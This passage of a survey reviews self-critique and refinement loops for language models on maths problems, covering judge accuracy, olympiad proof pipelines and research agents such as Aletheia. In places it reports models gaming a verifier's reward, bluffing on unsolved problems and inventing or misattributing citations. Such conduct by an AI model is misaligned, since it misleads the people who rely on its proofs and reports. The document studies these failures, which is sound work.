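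In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how strong the second effect can be. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. A loop that rewrote only the solutions this judge rejected could repair at most 17% of Qwen3-32B's mistakes.

Weaker models made more arithmetic slips and contradicted themselves more often. Stronger models tended to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake. *ARBOR* (2026) found something similar in Qwen3 traces at 1.7B, 8B and 32B. Most kinds of repetition and unsupported single steps became rarer with size, but failures to explore an idea properly and mistakes in accepting or rejecting a whole line of reasoning did not.

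A better judge also helps less on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by averaging the share of correct solutions they approved and the share of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing would score 50%. On problems of medium difficulty, this score rose steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard ones, it levelled off at about 65%. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, it had made an error in its own working. The main patterns also held for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with long reasoning switched on.

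In the 37-model study from the previous section, Lu and colleagues found that larger judges rejected fewer right solutions but didn't reliably approve fewer wrong ones. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers. This suggests that a round's harm rate should fall as models get larger, but its repair rate may not rise.

### Size or training recipe

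Most small reasoning models were trained on traces from larger models, so comparing such a model with its teacher changes both the size and the training. The models that Bilal and colleagues compared also differed in more than size. Their loop helped the 1.5B model more than the 7B one, but only the 7B model was specialised for mathematics.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning, which makes it easier to separate the two. Tsui measured how often they still reached the right answer after an error planted in their own reply:

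| Model | Without long reasoning | "Wait" added after the error | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Long reasoning added 55 to 85 points. Increasing model size from 14 to 235 billion parameters added 21 points without long reasoning and only three with it. How often models check their work evidently depends much more on whether they use long reasoning than on their size. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports the same contrast on MATH-500, where self-correction appeared in 60% to 92% of responses from Qwen3 reasoning models of 0.6B to 32B, and in fewer than 5% of those from ordinary Qwen2.5 models.

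Size can make up for some of the lack of reasoning training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also planted errors in the models' reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, two ordinary models with 70 and 72 billion parameters recovered about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model.

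Training a small model on a large model's reasoning traces may not make it as able to reject a wrong answer it has been shown. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models GSM8K problems with worked solutions in which the stated answer was wrong and conflicted with the working. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 47% to 100% of the time, while the rate was close to zero at 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a larger model's traces, adopted it 98% of the time. A model that relied this heavily on its previous answer would repair very little in a critique loop, although writing a long new trace for a competition problem may give it more chance to notice a conflict.

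When the training is similar, the larger model usually revises better. In *ScRPO* (2025), which trains two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to correct their own failed solutions, the 7B model consistently succeeded more often than the 1.5B model. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports gains of 1.3 to 6.0 points from repeated refinement on AIME 2025 and concludes that larger models, up to 14B, use the extra passes better. These results and the matched comparison by Lee, Kang and colleagues make the second expectation more convincing among small models. The first expectation still holds for gains measured in points, since a weak model has more room to improve.

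### The largest models

Much less is known about frontier models, because their developers seldom publish accuracy after each round of revision and many don't disclose parameter counts. In the RefineBench tests, Lee, Kim and colleagues found that proprietary reasoning models generally gained up to 2.6 points from unaided revision, while most other models lost up to 2.5. DeepSeek's reasoning models mostly got worse even though some are large, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

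AIME can no longer show whether refinement helps these models, because they solve so many problems that even a tiny harm rate matters. Measuring a harm rate of 0.1% would take thousands of right answers, since refinement would make only one in 1,000 wrong on average. Sixteen runs on both 2026 papers, which have 30 problems in total, would provide fewer than 500 right answers.

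## Whether the loop works on olympiad proofs

Models have more room to improve on olympiad proofs than on AIME, but a majority vote can't choose among proofs. Every attempt at a "prove that" problem ends with the same statement, whether or not the argument holds, so a person or a model has to judge each argument.

Finding the right answer is also much easier than proving it. Li and colleagues started with a 30-billion-parameter model that scored about 69% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers, but 20% on IMO-ProofBench, whose 60 problems require full proofs. A first stage of training on rigorous solutions lowered its AnswerBench score to 59.8% but raised its score on ProofBench Advanced, the harder half of the proof problems, from 6.2% to 14.8%.

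A written critique could be more useful for proofs than for short answers. It can identify a step that lacks justification, and the next draft can add the justification and keep the rest. Graders also give marks for incomplete proofs, so even a partial repair can raise the score. But if the model doesn't detect the gap, further rounds may only make an invalid proof more convincing.

### A loop around existing models

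Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a critique loop from prompts alone, with no extra training. One model plays every part:

1. **Solve.** The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews its draft and continues working on it.
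3. **Verify.** In a separate request, the model checks the solution step by step and writes a "bug report". The prompt forbids it to fix anything.
4. **Review the report.** This optional step deletes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the solution with the report in view, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or decline.** The loop accepts a solution that passes five checks and declines one that keeps showing serious faults.

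The bug report separates two kinds of fault. A *critical error*, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D, breaks the argument. The verifier then ignores everything that depends on that step but still checks independent parts of the proof. A *justification gap* is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The verifier assumes the step is true and checks the rest of the proof. If the solver disagrees with a reported fault, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly.

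The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, but five complete solutions are worth 35 of 42 points, or 83.3%. Their baseline scores come from MathArena, which had each model write 32 independent solutions to every problem and choose its best one for human grading. Those scores were much lower, at 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

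But the two sides did not get the same compute. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" for each problem until it produced a solution. Gemini's first attempts also almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens, which they say is too few for a typical IMO problem, so Step 2 helped partly by giving the model more room to finish. More room to reason can help more than criticism. On short-answer problems, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, found that a small model improved more by repeatedly summarising its work and continuing from the summary than by verifying or refining its solutions.

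A later test by MathArena is more convincing because outsiders ran it on new problems. They used the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have ranked third among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have ranked 92nd.

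All three models failed Problem 6 of the IMO, which asks for the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid under certain rules. Gemini found the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Its proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares. Because arrangements with fewer tiles exist, filling gaps in this argument could not have produced a correct proof, and the model needed to abandon its answer.

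### Training a model to judge proofs

The verifier in that pipeline is an ordinary model with a careful prompt, and Huang and Yang report only informal impressions of its reliability. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier instead. They had noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to rate the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

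They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, generated proofs with an earlier model, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier predicts s′, the reward is

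1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the output follows the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it invents the faults it lists, and a refinement based on those faults would be worthless. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the alleged faults exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. That quality was measured by the meta-verifier, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

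The last step was to train the proof writer to criticise itself. It writes a proof and then an assessment in the verifier's format. Its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where s is now the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the grade the writer gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. If m is 1, the reward works out as follows:

| Proof | Writer's own grade | Reward |
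|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays best. This differs from ThinkTwice, which rewards only the final answer.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find. In the last two cycles of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human graders with repeated checks by the verifier. A proof received a low grade only if enough separate critiques gave that grade and the meta-verifier confirmed those critiques. It received the top grade, 1, only if no critique found a real fault.

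They tested refinement on the 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO. For each problem they ran 32 separate chains, each with a first attempt and up to seven rounds of refinement. A chain stopped when the writer gave itself full marks. Raising the limit on rounds substantially improved the average quality of the final proofs. Picking the proof that the writer had graded highest among the 32 improved the result much further, so the writer's grades helped separate good proofs from bad ones.

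The trained verifier that graded this experiment had also provided the writer's reward in training. A writer that had learned to score well with that verifier would appear to improve even where a mathematician saw no difference. Shao and colleagues also explain that the model often recognised that a proof was incomplete but could not fix it within the limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt.

The search was much wider for whole contests. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked every proof 64 times. It then refined the 64 best proofs, using critiques that mostly reported faults, and added the new proofs to the pool. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 iterations. Human experts graded the proofs, and the model solved five of six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest where the best human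 score was 90. A single model wrote, judged and refined everything, so this is literally self-critique. But we can't tell from the contest scores how many problems the model had already solved in its first 64 proofs.

### Two models with 30 billion parameters

Two groups applied these loops to much smaller models in 2026. Li and colleagues ran a version of Huang and Yang's loop on their model, SU-01, and report scores with and without it:

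| Test | SU-01, one attempt | SU-01 with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| USAMO 2026 | 15 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| ProofBench, Basic | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| ProofBench, Advanced | 38.1% | 49.5% |

The USAMO result equals the best human score that year. Scores on three of the problems rose from 0 or 1 point to full marks, so the loop did more than make small fixes to nearly complete proofs. At the IMO, by contrast, two of the four scores that improved were already at 6 points.

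On the two contests, human experts graded the proofs from the loop, while an automatic grader scored the single attempts. Differences between the graders could explain a few points, but hardly 14 or 20. The difference in compute matters more, because the loop uses far more tokens. In the USAMO runs, the median length was 106,000 tokens for a first attempt, 83,000 for a refinement and 28,700 for a check. Even a proof that needed only one refinement and then passed five checks would take about 330,000 tokens, three times as many as a single attempt. A fair comparison would give the model at least three attempts and let it choose among them.

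SU-01 was also trained to check and repair proofs, as the loop requires. Its training data included examples of both, and during reinforcement learning its failed proofs were reused as refinement tasks, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge. The loop's success with SU-01 is therefore weak evidence that it would help a model without such training.

The other small model comes from NVIDIA. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the search from DeepSeekMath-V2, usually with 128 first attempts and 64 checks of each. The model scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO. A former IMO gold medallist graded every solution except the one to Problem 2, which a language model graded because its long coordinate calculations were hard to check by hand.

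On the Advanced half of ProofBench, the system's score rose from 40.7% at round 0 to 53.4% at round 4. The round 0 score already reflects a search, since the system could choose among many proofs. When Li and colleagues tested the same model without the loop, it scored 28.6%. If the scores are comparable, wide sampling and selection added about 12 points and four rounds of refinement added about 13. This split is only a rough guide because the two groups used different grading procedures.

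The grading rule can change such scores by as much as the loop does. Yang, Liu and colleagues had a language model grade each proof 64 times. When they averaged the grades, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 73.8% on the Advanced problems, above the 61.9% human experts had given it. They therefore gave a proof zero if any of its 64 grades was zero, which lowered the score to 57.7%.

### The Nemotron entry at the 2026 IMO

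In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a larger NVIDIA system that officially took part in the 2026 IMO. They published the models, the code and an account of the compute, so readers can see where the points came from.

The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. One was the general release, unchanged. The second had extra fine-tuning on 414,890 examples, of which 57% were checks of proofs and 16% refinements. The third had extra reinforcement learning on writing proofs. For each problem, the search worked as follows:

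1. **First attempts.** Each version writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts that suggest different strategies, such as proving small lemmas first or looking for counterexamples. That makes 384 proofs.
2. **Judgement.** The two specialised versions each judge every proof eight times, scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements are 1.
3. **Refinement.** If it accepts none, it takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, adds up to eight critiques to each, and asks all three versions for four revisions. That makes up to 192 new proofs, which join the old ones in a pool.
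4. **Repetition.** Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the system accepts a proof, with at most eight rounds including the first attempts.
5. **Selection.** The three versions grade each finalist 48 times on the IMO's seven-point scale, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

The official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff of 29. In the table, round 0 means the first attempts:

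| Problem | Points | Round that produced the submitted proof | Tokens used by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 million |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 227 million |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 106 million |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 20 million |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 36 million |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 312 million |

Proofs from round 0 earned 22 of the 30 points. Refinement produced the proof of Problem 2 and added one point on Problem 6. The system would have missed gold without a solution to Problem 2, but most of the score came from writing hundreds of proofs and recognising the good ones.

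The search also stopped improving well before the end of a four-and-a-half-hour contest session. The system had its four complete proofs within 76 minutes and the other two submissions within 100 minutes.

On Problems 3 and 6, the search ran until the deadline. The judges had apparently never accepted a proof unanimously, so the system submitted its highest-ranked ones. The system's own judges gave the full submission about 32 points, and so did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. With 28 points for the four complete proofs, this implies about four points for Problems 3 and 6 together. The mathematicians who officially graded the proofs gave half that. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the models share. If they are right, adding judge models from other companies won't always expose a bad proof.

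The search continued after the deadline. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, round 7 produced a better proof of Problem 6. The judges ranked it above the submitted proof but did not accept it. In an unofficial regrade, a panel of independent mathematicians without the official marking scheme gave it 4 of 7 points, which would raise the total to 33. The extra search on this problem used about 610 million tokens. The result on Problem 3 did not improve.

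### Refinement, selection and a second model

Moshkov and colleagues also tested parts of the system on 30 problems, worth 210 points in all. In the first three columns below, a single version of the model writes, judges and refines every proof, starting with 128 attempts and adding up to 128 revisions per round. The last column is the full system. The table gives the separate jury's scores for accepted proofs, with the number of problems in brackets:

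| Round | General release | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 1 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 2 | 93 (15) | 109 (16) | 112 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 128 (20) | 137 (20) | 140 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 7 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 7, with the best unaccepted proofs | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

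The general release had no extra training for this task, yet the number of problems for which it had accepted proofs rose from five to 23, and its final score was only three points below the fine-tuned version's. Strong models may therefore need less special training in self-critique than Xu and colleagues found necessary for small ones.

But the choice of problems exaggerates the improvement across rounds. Moshkov and colleagues chose the 30 problems using an earlier run of the general release, which first succeeded on ten of them between rounds 2 and 7. A repeat run was therefore bound to improve slowly over several rounds. The counts for round 0 are also low because a correct proof isn't counted until the strict judges accept it.

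A better comparison uses the highest-ranked proof for each problem, accepted or not. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, 128 first attempts scored 135 points, and 256 scored 139. Seven rounds of refinement, starting from a comparable 128 attempts, reached 180. The budgets aren't equal, because the refinement run wrote several times as many proofs and judged them more thoroughly. But doubling the number of attempts added only four points, so more sampling alone would probably not have reached 180.

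The full system's 384 first attempts were already worth 158 points, and its final score was 188. So about five-sixths of the result came from wide sampling and selection. Refinement accounts for at most the other 30 points, some of which may have come from the larger panel that chose the final proofs.

Part of the benefit of wide sampling came from using two versions of the model, each of which could prove things the other could not. Adding 64 proofs by the fine-tuned version to 128 by the reinforcement-learning version gave 159 points, 20 more than 256 proofs by the reinforcement-learning version alone, which used almost the same number of tokens.

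**How good the judges were.** In another test, Moshkov and colleagues compared acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs, using the separate jury's verdicts as the truth:

| Judges and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
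| Both specialised versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The special training made a large difference here. The rule used at the IMO rejected four out of five correct proofs, but that was a reasonable tradeoff because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can refine it or submit it later, while accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The pool also keeps the old proof after a revision, so a bad rewrite does harm only if the judges rank it above the original.

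The judges sometimes accepted flawed proofs even when they were unanimous. Of the 25 proofs they accepted unanimously, the jury gave 23 full marks, one 6 points and one zero. The proof that scored zero relied on a false claim about permuting columns, and a counterexample disproved its answer. SU-01 had failed Problem 6 at the 2025 IMO with an invalid step of the same kind. The true error rate could be higher, because the same jury had overrated the proofs at the IMO.

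Judging proofs with less compute did not work well. In one experiment, the system judged each first attempt three times and kept the 32 rated highest for refinement. On 44% of the problems that the standard search had solved through refinement, this discarded the first attempt that had led to the successful proof. A first attempt that looks poor may contain the right idea, and three quick judgements were often not enough to detect it.

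Showing the model several proofs at once made no difference. Of the 47 problems without an accepted proof after round 0, the model solved 22 in the next round whether it refined one proof at a time or combined four dissimilar ones. On short-answer problems, Venkatraman and colleagues had found a clear benefit from showing the model more than one solution. The result may differ for proofs because the critiques already give the model a reason not to copy the old argument, though the experiment didn't test this.

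None of these tests removed only the text of the critiques, and the judges had many revisions to choose from. The share of the 30 points that came from the critiques themselves is therefore unknown.

Lean checks every step of a proof by computer, so the result doesn't depend on judges who can miss errors. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counted a 2026 IMO problem as solved only if the proof passed this check. It compared a single agent with a larger system that added an independent reviewer, repeated revision and a library of known results. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems with both, which suggests that the best models no longer need a loop for IMO problems. With the larger system, Kimi K3 improved from four problems to six and GLM-5.3 from two to four, while DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at four. The larger system also used more compute, and the comparison doesn't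 separate the reviewer's effect from that of the other additions.

### Research problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built for research mathematics. A generator proposes a solution and a verifier checks it in natural language. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), the verifier can approve the solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or send the problem back to the generator for a fresh start. Starting over matters for cases like the tiling problem, where repairing the old argument is a waste of effort.

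All three parts run on Gemini Deep Think, so the system criticises its own work. Feng and colleagues observed that when the model later saw its finished solution without the reasoning, it recognised flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff when it can't solve a problem, or that a long trace may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

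Deep Think is a useful baseline for the loop because it explores several ideas in parallel. On the Advanced half of ProofBench, it reached about 90% at its highest compute setting, while Aletheia scored 93% with less compute. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Deep Think peaked at about 38% and Aletheia scored about 46%. Human experts graded these results. The olympiad difference is only about one problem in 30, but Aletheia's loop did at least as well as Deep Think's parallel exploration with the same underlying model.

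Aletheia can also report that it failed to solve a problem. It returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. For a mathematician who has to check every proof, an agent that gives no answer when it fails may be more useful than one that solves slightly more problems but always submits something.

The verifier is less reliable on open problems. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia resolved four open questions from a database of 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that most of the four turned out to be quite elementary. Human graders found only 63 of its 212 candidate solutions technically correct, and 13 of those answered the question as intended. Checking a valid proof step by step won't reveal that it solves an easier problem than the one Erdős meant.

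Citations cause another problem that doesn't arise in olympiads. Without internet access, the model invented papers. After training with search tools, it usually cited real ones, but sometimes for results they don't contain. For example, it attributed a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos that doesn't contain it. A critic can't catch this kind of error from memory, because it has to read the paper.

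Aletheia's successes include completing a calculation in arithmetic geometry without human help and producing the basis for a research paper. *FirstProof* was a more controlled test, made up of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept private. Aletheia solved six, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

Newer agents keep the loop but share results among many workers. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes systems such as Danus, which stores intermediate claims in a common graph after a separate language model has reviewed them. If the reviewer approves a false claim, every worker can build on it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) covers OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real, much like DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. The same notes compare two attempts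 to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. GPT-6 Astra failed even with an expert's guidance, while Pharos, a research agent built on the same model, found a proof by itself in 20 hours.
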